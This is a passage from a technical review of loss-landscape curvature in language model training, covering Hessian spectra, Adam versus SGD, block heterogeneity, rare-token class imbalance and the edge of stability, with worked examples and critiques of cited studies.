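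At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum has a distinct head of about 8,000 eigenvalues, close to the vocabulary size of 8,192. The corresponding eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding layer. A language model is a classifier with one class per token, and earlier studies of small image classifiers found roughly as many outlying eigenvalues as classes.

With batches of 1,024 sequences, the unembedding layer no longer dominates the head of the spectrum. Meterez and colleagues suggest that Adam corrects fully for this layer's curvature when batches are large, but only by the square root of the curvature when they are small. With small batches, the squared gradients that Adam averages are mostly noise, and under cross-entropy the variance of that noise is roughly proportional to curvature. Adam divides by the square root of this average, which reduces a ten-thousandfold spread in curvature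 to a hundredfold one.

Beyond the head, the eigenvalues follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is the rank from largest to smallest. The exponent $\alpha$ is about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. The Hessian's small eigenvalues therefore fall off more slowly, so the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out seems to matter most in the flatter directions. The Hessian estimates have wider error bands. The eigenvectors in the tail are spread over all types of layers, roughly in proportion to each type's number of parameters.

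Meterez and colleagues call the tail "universal" because its shape was the same at every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling. The match is closest for the Gauss-Newton matrix, over ranks from about 100,000 to 10 million. Adam can shift the whole tail up or down relative to the head, but it doesn't make the tail less steep. With $\alpha = 0.96$, the curvature at rank 10 million is about 80 times smaller than at rank 100,000, both before and after rescaling. Adam could still help by lowering the head, which limits the learning rate. Lowering the head tenfold relative to the tail would let every tail direction learn ten times faster.

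Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) had already reported power-law spectra in trained networks in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*. How far down the spectrum the power law extends in a language model is unknown. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) estimates that the probe of Meterez and colleagues resolves about 3 million eigenvalues, or 2 percent of the total. Even rank 10 million is only 6 percent of the way down the list. Extrapolating to the smaller eigenvalues is risky. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) used models small enough to compute every eigenvalue, and found that a power law fitted to the largest ones matched them well but overestimated the smaller ones.

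### Negative curvature and nearly dead neurons

The Hessian rescaled by Adam also has large negative eigenvalues. At a batch size of 64 they are as large in magnitude as the positive ones, and at 1,024 they are much larger. Their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the first matrix of the feed-forward layers.

Meterez and colleagues suspect that the extreme eigenvalues come from nearly dead neurons, which almost never activate. The weights of such a neuron get almost no gradient, so Adam's running average of squared gradients, $\hat v$, falls toward zero, and Adam then divides by a tiny number. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, as in these runs, this rescaling can magnify a curvature of $-0.0001$ to as much as $-10{,}000$. On this account, the loss itself need not be sharply curved to produce the extreme values. A simple test would be to repeat the probe with a larger $\epsilon$, which should shrink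 these eigenvalues and leave most of the others unchanged.

### What a 1/i spectrum means for gradient descent

The Gauss-Newton exponent is close enough to 1 that $\lambda_i = \lambda_1/i$ is a reasonable simplification. With a step size of $1/\lambda_1$ and exact gradients, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along direction $i$ by $1 - 1/i$. Reducing that error a hundredfold takes about $4.6i$ steps, or only about $2.3\sqrt i$ steps with momentum tuned for curvatures from $\lambda_1/i$ to $\lambda_1$.

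| Direction $i$ | Gradient descent | With tuned momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 steps | 7 steps |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 73 |
| 1 million | 4.6 million | 2,300 |
| 168 million | 770 million | 30,000 |

The last row assumes that the power law continues to the end of the spectrum.

A run on 3 billion tokens with batches of 1,024 sequences has about 2,900 steps. In that many steps, plain gradient descent would reduce the error a hundredfold in only about 600 of the 168 million directions. With momentum, this rises to over a million directions, but only if gradient noise doesn't interfere.

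Given these numbers, a condition number that excludes curvatures too small to affect the run seems more useful. In a run of $T$ steps, gradient descent barely moves along directions with curvature far below $\lambda_1/T$. In these directions, a curvature of $10^{-9}$ has the same effect on the run as a curvature of zero. The largest ratio of curvatures that matters is therefore about $T$, or about $T^2$ with momentum.

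### Where the remaining loss lies

Slow directions do little harm if they contain little of the loss. For a quadratic with positive eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $u_i$, the gap to the minimum is

$$f(\theta) - f^* = \sum_i \frac{(u_i^\top \nabla f(\theta))^2}{2\lambda_i} .$$

Theorists often assume that the terms of this sum shrink as $i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$, so that a limited number of directions accounts for nearly all of the remaining loss. This $\beta$ is called the source exponent and is unrelated to momentum. Meterez and colleagues measured it by starting a second probe from the gradient instead of a random vector. At the end of training, with Adam's rescaling included, they found $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian in the resolvable part of the tail. The estimates required heavy smoothing, but they are well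 below 1.

If one value of $\beta$ held for all 168 million directions, the first 8,192 would account for over 99 percent of the remaining loss at $\beta = 1.5$, but only about 0.02 percent at $\beta = 0.15$. At $\beta = 0.15$, even the first 10 million would account for only 9 percent, so most of the loss still removable under the quadratic model would lie in directions too flat for the probe to resolve.

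However, not all of this loss may be within reach. With $\alpha = 0.96$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the distance to the minimum along direction $i$ grows as $i^{0.4}$, so removing the loss in the flattest directions takes the longest moves, which may go beyond the region where the quadratic is accurate. (How long such quadratics predict real training is a separate question, which Meterez and colleagues also tested.)

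For $\beta < 1$, theory predicts that the error left over from the starting point falls exponentially after a time of order $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. Noise then dominates, and with averaging the loss gap shrinks as $1/T$. Meterez and colleagues fitted $f^* + AT^{-\gamma}$ to the losses from their runs and found $\gamma \approx 1$ in nearly all of them, as predicted. But $p^{0.96}$ is about 79 million for this model. Their runs cover 3 billion tokens but at most 2.9 million optimizer steps, so it isn't clear that they are long enough for this explanation to apply.

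### Spectra of models up to 120 billion parameters

Deep probes are impractical for larger models. One vector for a model with 120 billion parameters takes 480 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, so storing 1,200 of them would take 576 terabytes. Researchers have therefore used about ten steps without re-orthogonalization.

Granziol examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model. On Wikipedia text, nine of the ten Ritz values ranged from about $-82{,}000$ to $21{,}000$, but their weights add up to only $7 \times 10^{-10}$, or about 50 of the 70 billion directions. The tenth Ritz value, 0.0145, represents the remaining directions.

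These numbers illustrate the problem with the textbook ratio. Dividing the largest Ritz value by the smallest positive one gives about 1.5 million on the Wikipedia text and 21 billion on news text, where the divisor was 0.0000011. Granziol notes that repeating the Wikipedia probe with another random vector would probably also give a value near zero. A ten-step probe cannot show whether these directions are exactly flat or only nearly so.

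Granziol and Juarev extended the analysis to OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, using 64-token Wikipedia passages, and again found very large negative eigenvalues. They take this as a sign that the model has not memorized the text, since the loss could still fall steeply, and suggest a possible link to hallucination, though they call the result only indicative. The inference is weak because normalization alone can produce negative curvature wherever the gradient is nonzero.

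The choice of data probably explains part of the negative curvature. When Granziol probed the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on its own training data, the negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample grew, but large negative eigenvalues remained on Wikipedia text outside that data. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek has published its training data, so the probes of their models measured a different loss from the one that training minimized.

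With ten steps, these probes can at best resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest. They roughly estimate the extreme eigenvalues but cannot show whether the power-law tail found at 150 million parameters also exists in much larger models.

### Cheaper substitutes for the condition number

Jiang, Malik and Li (2022), in *How Does Adaptive Optimization Impact Local Neural Network Geometry?*, proposed a measure that needs no eigenvalues:

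$$R = \frac{\max_i |H_{ii}|}{\mathrm{median}_i\, |H_{ii}|} .$$

The diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the curvature along a single parameter, which suits Adam because Adam rescales each parameter's update separately. Jiang and colleagues used the median in the denominator of their ratio $R$ because a single parameter with almost no effect on the loss would make a ratio to the minimum extremely large. They estimated $R$ for each layer from 200 randomly chosen parameters. Ahn and colleagues used the same kind of ratio to compare SGD and Adam in linear attention.

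In most layers of small Transformers, $R$ was lower under Adam than under SGD with momentum. During fine-tuning of a small BERT model, $R$ under SGD was typically 1.4 to 2 times its value under Adam. In one layer of a translation model, it was 46 under SGD and 5.7 under Adam. With random target words, where SGD stalled after about 400 steps, $R$ in another layer was 602 under SGD and 3.5 under Adam.

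Adam's values remained lower in most layers when Jiang and colleagues compared points with equal loss, so its faster progress probably doesn't fully explain the difference. They also continued training with SGD from two points of equal loss, one reached by Adam and one by SGD, and the run from Adam's point reached a lower loss. This suggests that Adam moves to regions where training is easier, in addition to coping better with uneven curvature.

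The first few layers did not follow the pattern, and with strong weight decay Adam sometimes trained faster despite having the higher $R$.

$R$ can also fail to reveal poor conditioning. In the valley rotated by 45 degrees, both diagonal entries are 50.5, so $R = 1$ although the condition number is 100. In a large network, each diagonal entry averages over many eigenvalues, which hides most of their spread. A layer with $R = 5$ can therefore have curvatures that differ by a factor of a million.

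### How many steps poor conditioning costs

A more direct approach is to correct for the curvature and count how many steps this saves. The Gauss-Newton method replaces the gradient step with a step to $\theta - G^{-1}\nabla f(\theta)$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. On the valley $\tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2)$, this reaches the minimum in one step, whatever the condition number.

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, applied it to Transformers with up to 150 million parameters. Since $G$ is too large to invert, they built the quadratic model of the loss around the current weights and minimized it approximately with many small steps of Muon. They then chose how far to move with a line search on the true loss. All runs started from a model trained briefly with AdamW.

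In experiments by Abreu and colleagues, the Gauss-Newton method reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps. SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates, took 292 steps. That is about 5 times as many as Gauss-Newton, and Muon took about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton. The researchers used batches of 240 million tokens for Gauss-Newton and SOAP and 40 million for Muon, sizes beyond which larger batches no longer saved steps. Batches this large remove most of the gradient noise, so the extra steps that SOAP and Muon needed are due to poor conditioning.

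A comparison on 3 billion tokens gives a rough figure for AdamW. Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps with batches of 120 million tokens. AdamW reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens, which takes about 2,500 steps, or 125 times as many. Noise explains part of the difference, since AdamW can use batches of up to about 4 million tokens before the savings in steps level off. If its step count fell in proportion up to that batch size, AdamW would need about 750 steps, and the factor would be nearer 40.

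Poor conditioning may slow training more than this result suggests, because Abreu and colleagues did not solve the inner problem exactly. With inner batches of 128 sequences, each Gauss-Newton step on 240 million tokens contains about 1,800 Muon steps, or roughly 100,000 over the whole run. The inner problem is itself poorly conditioned, and 1,800 steps are too few to make much progress in its flattest directions. Solving it more accurately might therefore reduce the number of Gauss-Newton steps below 54. The quadratic model also limits progress, because it is accurate only near the current weights. Keeping the full cross-entropy loss on the linearized network made little difference, so most of the quadratic model's error probably comes from linearizing the network.

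At batch sizes up to about 4 million tokens, Gauss-Newton did no better than SOAP. This fits the earlier suggestion that noise hides the effects of uneven curvature when batches are small.

A version that corrected each layer separately, ignoring curvature between layers, needed 78 steps, even with batches half as large. This is surprising because Granziol and Juarev found that dropping the cross-layer terms gives a poor approximation of the Hessian. Curvature within layers seems to matter most for training speed.

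## Unequal curvature across layers and rare words

The spectrum of the whole Hessian does not explain why SGD keeps up with Adam on some networks and falls behind on others. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three Transformers with two convolutional networks, image classifiers that apply the same small filters all over a picture. SGD matches Adam on the convolutional networks but does much worse on the Transformers. The full spectra of the two kinds of network, once rescaled to a common size, looked much the same. They were roughly symmetric around zero at initialization, and training removed most of the negative eigenvalues, leaving a bulk with some outliers.

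A spectrum lists a network's curvatures but doesn't show which parameters they belong to. This matters when comparing SGD with Adam, because SGD uses one learning rate for all parameters, while Adam uses a separate one for each.

### Comparing spectra block by block

Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a separate spectrum for each block of parameters. They divided the model into blocks as the software library PyTorch does, so the embedding table is one block and each layer's query, key and value matrices are three separate blocks. Block heterogeneity means that these spectra differ greatly between blocks. They measured it by averaging the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, over all pairs of blocks at initialization.

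| Model | Average distance between blocks | SGD compared with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | about 0.1 | on par |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned after pretraining | 19 | slower, similar final loss |
| MLP-Mixer (images, no attention) | 35 | worse |
| BERT | 53 | much worse |
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | 83 | much worse |
| ViT-base (a Transformer for images) | 286 | much worse |

The usual Jensen–Shannon distance cannot exceed 1, so these values must be on some other scale and can only be compared with each other. The distance also doesn't show how much larger one block's curvature is than another's. Two spectra that don't overlap are equally far apart on the usual scale whether their curvatures differ by a factor of 10 or 10,000.

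The pattern does not require attention, because MLP-Mixer shows it with only feed-forward layers. Zhang and colleagues also created heterogeneity on purpose by taking a four-layer feed-forward network that classifies handwritten digits and rescaling its layers by a constant. As they increased the heterogeneity, SGD's best test accuracy fell further behind Adam's, even with a tuned learning rate. In the image Transformer, heterogeneity tended to shrink during training, and SGD did better when it started from a half-trained model.

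### One learning rate for two blocks

A quadratic with four parameters shows why the location of the curvature matters. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 w^\top H w$ with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 75 & 25 & 0 & 0 \\ 25 & 75 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first block has curvatures 100 and 50, and the second has 1 and 0.5. The condition number is 200 for the whole matrix but only 2 for each block. With the best single learning rate, gradient descent needs 461 steps to shrink the error a hundredfold. If each block had its own learning rate, 5 steps would be enough.

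Adam gets close to this without knowing where the blocks are. A simplified version with no momentum divides each coordinate of every gradient by the size of that coordinate in the first gradient. At the starting point $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, the first gradient is $(75, 25, 0.75, 0.25)$. Dividing by these numbers turns both blocks into the same matrix, which removes the hundredfold difference between them. The condition number within each block rises from 2 to 3.7, but the error shrinks a hundredfold in 9 steps.

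The same four curvatures can be rearranged so that one block has 100 and 0.5 and the other has 50 and 1, again rotated by 45 degrees. Gradient descent still needs 461 steps. From the same starting point, Adam now needs about 461 as well, because the large differences in curvature are within each block, where Adam has almost no differences between parameters to correct.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with nine curvatures and a condition number of 5,000. Gradient descent performed much worse than Adam when the blocks were $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{99,100,101\}$ and $\{4998,4999,5000\}$, but about as well when the same nine values were spread evenly among the blocks. The full Hessian has the same spectrum in both cases, so the difference must come from the arrangement.

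They prove that gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the full condition number $\kappa$, while simplified Adam needs at most a number proportional to $r \max_l \kappa_l$. Here $\kappa_l$ is the condition number of block $l$, and $r$ depends on the starting point and can be large. If both blocks in the four-parameter example start at $(1, -0.3)$, one gradient entry in each block is close to zero, and dividing by it raises the condition number from 3.7 to 31. Adam then needs 71 steps.

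In the nine-curvature example, Zhang and colleagues found $r \le 1{,}000$ in at least two thirds of random starts and concluded that Adam could be five times faster. That estimate treats every $\kappa_l$ as about 1, but the block $\{1,2,3\}$ has a condition number of 3. With $r = 1{,}000$, Adam could need up to 3,000 steps under the theorem to reduce the loss by a factor of $e$, while gradient descent needs at most about 1,250. The bound therefore doesn't prove that Adam is faster, although it clearly is in the simulation.

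The theorem also assumes exact gradients, a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, and denominators that stay fixed at their first values. If the denominators keep updating while the learning rate stays constant, Adam can oscillate around the minimum of a parabola instead of converging. The most important assumption is that the Hessian is exactly block-diagonal, with no curvature linking parameters in different blocks. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, reports that Adam does worse than gradient descent on random quadratics with dense Hessians.

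### How block-diagonal is the Hessian?

Cross-block curvature can matter even when it looks small. Take two blocks of one parameter each:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 9 \\ 9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A block with one parameter has a condition number of 1, so by the blockwise argument, conditioning should be perfect once each parameter has the right learning rate. The actual condition number falls from 535 to 19. It stays far above 1 because of an entry less than a tenth the size of the largest.

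A large number of output classes makes parts of the Hessian nearly block-diagonal, according to Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*. Their blocks are much smaller than whole matrices. Each contains only the weights that lead into a single neuron or a single output class. For the output layer the argument is short. If the model gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$ on input $x$, that example contributes

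$$p_i(1-p_i)\,xx^\top \quad \text{to the block for class } i, \qquad -p_ip_j\,xx^\top \quad \text{to the block linking } i \text{ and } j .$$

At initialization, each of the $C$ classes has a probability of about $1/C$, so a linking block is smaller than a diagonal one by a factor of $C-1$. The two are the same size with two classes, but the linking block is negligible with 50,000. In the previous layer, linking blocks involve sums of products of independent random weights. These products largely cancel, and the relative size of the linking blocks falls as $1/\sqrt C$.

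This overturned the explanation given by Collobert, who reported the block pattern in 2004 and attributed it to cross-entropy loss, because the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as predictions improve. Dong and colleagues point out that the same factor multiplies the diagonal blocks and the pattern is present before training. Collobert saw no block pattern with squared error, but he used only two classes.

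Even with 50,000 classes, the small blocks linking different classes add up in some directions. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all scores equally and leaves the softmax unchanged, so the true curvature in that direction is zero. The block-diagonal approximation gives it as much curvature as any other direction. For a random direction at initialization, by contrast, the approximation changes the output layer's $Hv$ by only about 0.4 percent.

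The proofs cover only curvature within a layer, for linear models and networks with one hidden layer, with random Gaussian inputs and untrained weights. Dong and colleagues found a clear striped pattern in the curvature between layers at initialization under cross-entropy, which faded as they trained a small network on synthetic data. Zhang's thesis reports that a four-layer network also starts with dense blocks between distant layers, and that these fade too. It explains the fading by saying that these terms are proportional to the remaining error, but this cannot be true of all cross-layer curvature. In the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the entry linking the two layers at $(1,1)$ is 1, as large as the diagonal entries, although the error is zero. That network has a single output, so it lies outside the large-$C$ theory, but it shows that cross-layer curvature can remain even when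 the fit is perfect.

Granziol and Juarev tested cross-layer curvature in a trained Qwen language model with 0.6 billion parameters, treating each of its 28 layers as one block. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector $v$, then set all of $v$ outside one layer to zero and multiplied again. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two results would agree within that layer, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1. Instead, the relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity averaged 0.31.

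With a random vector, the contribution from a layer's own block should be roughly perpendicular to the contribution from the rest. A cosine of 0.31 then means that the layer's own block supplies only about 10 percent of the squared length of the result. The remaining 90 percent is spread over 27 other layers, so a typical cross-layer block is about 60 percent as large as a layer's own block.

A second test, on a fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, gave a relative error of 1.21 and a cosine near zero. This looks more like measurement error than the even stronger coupling that Granziol and Juarev infer. Taken at face value, the two averages mean that a layer's own contribution is about 0.7 times as long as the full product but perpendicular to it. An exact Hessian should not produce this with random vectors, but independent errors in the two products would. The products were also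 more than 20 times shorter than in Qwen, which makes them more vulnerable to rounding error.

Different definitions of a block don't fully explain the conflict. If the whole Hessian were block-diagonal with one block per neuron, it would also be block-diagonal with one block per layer, because each layer's block contains the blocks of its neurons. The Qwen result therefore rules out a nearly block-diagonal Hessian for that model at any of these block sizes. It is compatible with what Dong and colleagues proved, since each layer's part of the Hessian can separate by neuron even when strong curvature links the layers. Repeating the masked test within one layer, with single matrices and then single rows, would check this directly.

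Cross-layer curvature may matter less for training speed than its size suggests. Abreu and colleagues tested a layer-by-layer correction that saved almost as many steps as the full Gauss-Newton method. Zhang's thesis cites that experiment as a sign that cross-layer curvature can be ignored with a suitable optimizer.

### Rare words as flat directions

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap to the data instead. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the $k$-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that follows this law, the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. The tokens beyond rank 1,000 make up about a third, although each accounts for less than one token in 11,000. If a model learns only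 the common tokens, much of the loss therefore remains.

Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and divided the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Adam lowered the loss on every group, while SGD made little or no progress on the groups of rare tokens. After 15,000 steps of SGD, the loss on the group with the rarest tokens was still higher than at the start.

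A simple quadratic captures the difficulty. Give each class one parameter and weight its loss by its frequency $\pi_k$:

$$f(w) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\tfrac12 w_k^2 .$$

The curvatures are now the class frequencies $\pi_k$, which fall off as $1/k$ under Zipf's law, like the simplified spectrum used earlier. So gradient descent again needs about $4.6k$ steps to reduce the error of class $k$ a hundredfold. Sign descent moves every parameter at the same speed, because $\pi_k$ does not affect the sign of the gradient.

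In a real output layer the link between frequency and curvature has to develop. At zero initialization every class has the same predicted probability, so all the class blocks of the Hessian are equal. Suppose the model then learns to give the correct class a probability $p$, and every wrong class a probability of order $1/C$. The block for class $k$ becomes approximately

$$p(1-p)\,\pi_k\,\bar H_k ,$$

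where $\bar H_k$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the examples of that class. The gradient for the class has size $(1-p)\,\pi_k\|\bar x_k\|$, where $\bar x_k$ is the average input. Both are proportional to $\pi_k$, so dividing by the size of the gradient also roughly corrects for curvature. The approximation needs $\pi_k$ to be well above $1/C$. With 50,000 tokens and Zipf frequencies, $\pi_k$ drops below $1/C$ at about rank 4,400, so the condition excludes more than 90 percent of the tokens, although these make up only about a fifth of the text. The approximation also depends on the model making progress. Kunstner and colleagues found the opposite correlation when they reversed the sign of all the weights.

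They proved how large the effect is in a special case. If all examples of a class share one input, and different classes have perpendicular inputs, the loss of class $k$ under gradient descent with very small steps falls with time $t$ as $1/(\pi_k t)$. A class a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency. The setup favors sign descent because the inputs lie along the coordinate axes. A single huge gradient step would also solve the problem.

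### Changing the class balance

Kunstner and colleagues' experiments support a causal role for class imbalance, because they changed the class frequencies while keeping the architecture fixed. They took a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 classes of five images each by stamping small barcodes onto copies of the digits. A convolutional network trained with gradient descent then made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half the data. When trained on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are equally common, the network reached negligible error within 200 steps, so the barcodes did not prevent learning.

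ResNet18 gave a similar result on about 10,000 images from ImageNet. SGD and Adam performed alike when every class had ten images, but SGD fell behind when class sizes followed $1/k$. The gap also appeared in a linear model with random inputs that were unrelated to the labels. Several of these experiments used the full dataset at every step, which rules out sampling noise as the cause.

Giving rare classes more weight in the loss, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$, also consistently improved on plain SGD in four tests, including one on a small Transformer. Full correction with $1/\pi_k$ sometimes made SGD perform worse because it changes the objective too much.

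When the inputs of different examples are nearly perpendicular, gradient descent learns each example independently, so class imbalance does not slow it. Adam can also beat SGD without imbalance. It did so on the linear attention model of Ahn and colleagues, which predicts a number rather than a class, and on the rescaled digit classifier, whose classes were balanced.

### A stable order among layer types

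Neither account predicts which parts of a Transformer are steepest. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, measured this in GPT-2 and LLaMA models and found a consistent order, from flattest to steepest:

$$\text{embedding} \ll \text{query, key} < \text{feed-forward} < \text{value, output} \ll \text{normalization}.$$

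"Output" here means the matrix at the end of an attention layer. The order appeared within the first 1,000 of 50,000 steps and lasted for the rest of training. There was no clear trend with depth.

Wang and colleagues define sharpness as the average diagonal entry of the Gauss-Newton matrix over all parameters of one type, so it measures typical curvature, not the largest eigenvalue. They partly explain the differences between types by noting that, in a product of factors, the derivative with respect to one factor is inversely proportional to that factor's size. A normalization layer also has only one scale per coordinate, while a matrix has thousands of entries per coordinate, so the sensitivity is spread over fewer parameters. The theorems give only upper bounds, which cannot establish the order of sharpness among parameter types.

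Raising the learning rate where the loss is flat can speed up training. Wang and colleagues kept the tuned AdamW rate for normalization layers and multiplied it by 10 for embeddings, 8 for queries and keys, 6 for feed-forward layers and 4 for value and output matrices. They tuned these factors once, on a model with 250 million parameters, and reused them for models with 120 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Training reached the same loss in roughly half the steps.

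On the 250-million-parameter LLaMA, the final loss fell from 2.834 to 2.784. Raising the learning rate for only the embeddings gave 2.818, and raising it for the feed-forward layers as well gave 2.791. Doubling the rate for normalization layers alone increased the loss slightly, to 2.837. Part of the gain could come from stronger weight decay, since raising the learning rate in AdamW also strengthens weight decay.

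The speedup means Adam only partly corrects the unevenness between layer types, probably because with small batches it divides by only the square root of the curvature, as in the spectra Meterez and colleagues measured. This would also explain why moderate factors worked better than factors proportional to the measured curvature.

### How far the two accounts agree

In the embedding and output layers, block heterogeneity and class imbalance can be the same thing, because each token has its own row of weights and a rare token's row has low curvature. Wang and colleagues found an especially wide spread of curvature within the embedding, which they attribute to differences in token frequency. In his thesis, Zhang tracked both layers in a small Transformer with 256 tokens whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The embedding rows differed in curvature from the start. The output rows had similar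 curvature at initialization and diverged during training, as the formulas of Kunstner and colleagues predict.

Both accounts also imply that a separate learning rate per row should give most of Adam's benefit. Adam-mini, an optimizer by Zhang and coworkers, does roughly this, using one rate per row for most matrices and one per attention head for queries and keys. Zhang's thesis reports that it performs at least as well as Adam with half the optimizer memory.

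Word frequencies cannot explain all of the heterogeneity. Zhang and colleagues measured it at initialization, before word frequencies affect curvature in the output layer, and found the most heterogeneity in an image model, so architecture must also contribute. Zhang's thesis identifies the softmax in attention as one source. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) finds that normalizing after the residual connection, rather than before the layer, increases the differences in gradient norm between blocks.

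The two accounts conflict most directly over image Transformers. ImageNet has nearly balanced classes, so the gap between Adam and SGD should be small there if class imbalance causes it, but large if block heterogeneity does. Zhang and colleagues report that SGD did much worse than Adam on ViT-base. Kunstner and colleagues trained a smaller image Transformer on the same dataset and found almost no difference in training loss. Model size or tuning could explain the disagreement. Training both sizes with the same tuning, and measuring heterogeneity in each, would show whether uneven blocks slow SGD when the classes are balanced.

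## How the learning rate sets the sharpness

Standard theory takes a smoothness constant $L$ as given and requires a learning rate below $2/L$. In neural network training, the learning rate also partly determines the curvature, because at a high learning rate the weights cannot stay in regions of very high curvature.

The two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ shows this. Gradient descent starts at $(10, 0.11)$, just off the valley floor, where the sharpness is about 100. At a learning rate of 0.019, the stability limit $2/\eta$ is 105, and the run settles at a nearby point in the valley, where the sharpness is still about 100. At 0.025, the limit is 80, which is below the starting sharpness. The error $ab-1$ flips sign at every step and at first grows by half each time, from 0.1 to more than 16. It then shrinks, and after about 20 steps the run settles at a different point in the valley, where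 the sharpness is about 51.

### Self-stabilization and progressive sharpening

A quadratic model of the loss, which keeps the curvature fixed, would predict that the second run diverges. The third-order term of the Taylor expansion prevents this. Let $S$ be the sharpness at $\theta$ and $u$ the matching unit eigenvector, and suppose the weights are a distance $x$ from $\theta$ along $u$. The gradient there is approximately

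$$\nabla f(\theta + xu) \approx \nabla f(\theta) + xS\,u + \tfrac{x^2}{2}\,\nabla S(\theta).$$

When the run bounces from side to side, $x$ changes sign, so the middle term largely cancels over two steps. The last term does not cancel, because $x^2$ is always positive. Gradient descent therefore also moves downhill on the sharpness, and faster when the bounces are wider. Damian and colleagues proposed this mechanism, self-stabilization, in 2022. In the two-weight loss, each step multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2(ab-1)^2$, so bouncing makes the weights more equal in size and lowers the sharpness.

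In many networks, a second tendency pushes the sharpness up during training as long as it is below the stability limit. This is called progressive sharpening. The two-weight loss shows a mild version, with the sharpness rising from 0.75 to 2 as the weights move from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to the valley at $(1,1)$.

The two tendencies together produce the edge of stability, which Cohen and colleagues described for full-batch gradient descent in 2021. Sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$, the weights start to oscillate, the oscillation pushes sharpness back down, and the cycle repeats. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer stretches, even though the descent lemma does not guarantee any decrease when $\eta = 2/S$.

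### Adam's limit is about 38/η

For Adam the relevant quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling by Adam's per-parameter step sizes. The limit is also higher, because Adam averages its gradients. Take one direction with preconditioned curvature $\lambda$ and let $\gamma$ be the weight decay. Exactly at the limit, the position $x$ and the averaged gradient $m$ change sign at every step without changing size. Putting this into the update for $m$ gives

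$$m = \frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\lambda x ,$$

so at $\beta_1 = 0.9$ only a nineteenth of the alternating gradient gets through the average. The position changes sign when $\eta m = (2 - \eta\gamma)x$, and combining the two equations gives the threshold

$$\lambda = \left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} .$$

In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) give a sharpness threshold that is about $38/\eta$ at $\beta_1 = 0.9$. Weight decay barely changes this threshold at typical settings. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.001$, a weight decay of $\gamma = 0.1$ lowers it from 38,000 to 37,998.

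Kalra and colleagues trained a GPT-style model with about 100 million parameters on web text, using AdamW and about a million tokens per step. At a constant learning rate, the preconditioned sharpness rose to the threshold and then oscillated around it. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the sharpness followed the threshold throughout. It fell as the learning rate increased during warmup, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decreased during the decay.

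### Curvature along the step

Sharpness describes the steepest direction, but the optimizer may hardly move in that direction. Directional sharpness measures the curvature along the step it actually takes. If the weights move by $-\eta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the optimizer's update direction and $g$ the gradient,

$$\lambda_{\text{dir}} = \frac{\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\Delta^\top g} .$$

On a quadratic, a step lowers the loss exactly when $\eta < 2/\lambda_{\text{dir}}$, where $\lambda_{\text{dir}}$ is the directional sharpness, the curvature along the step. For gradient descent, $\lambda_{\text{dir}}$ is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the share of the squared gradient norm along each eigenvector, so it never exceeds the sharpness. Pan and Li used directional sharpness in 2022 to study why Adam converges faster than SGD on Transformers.

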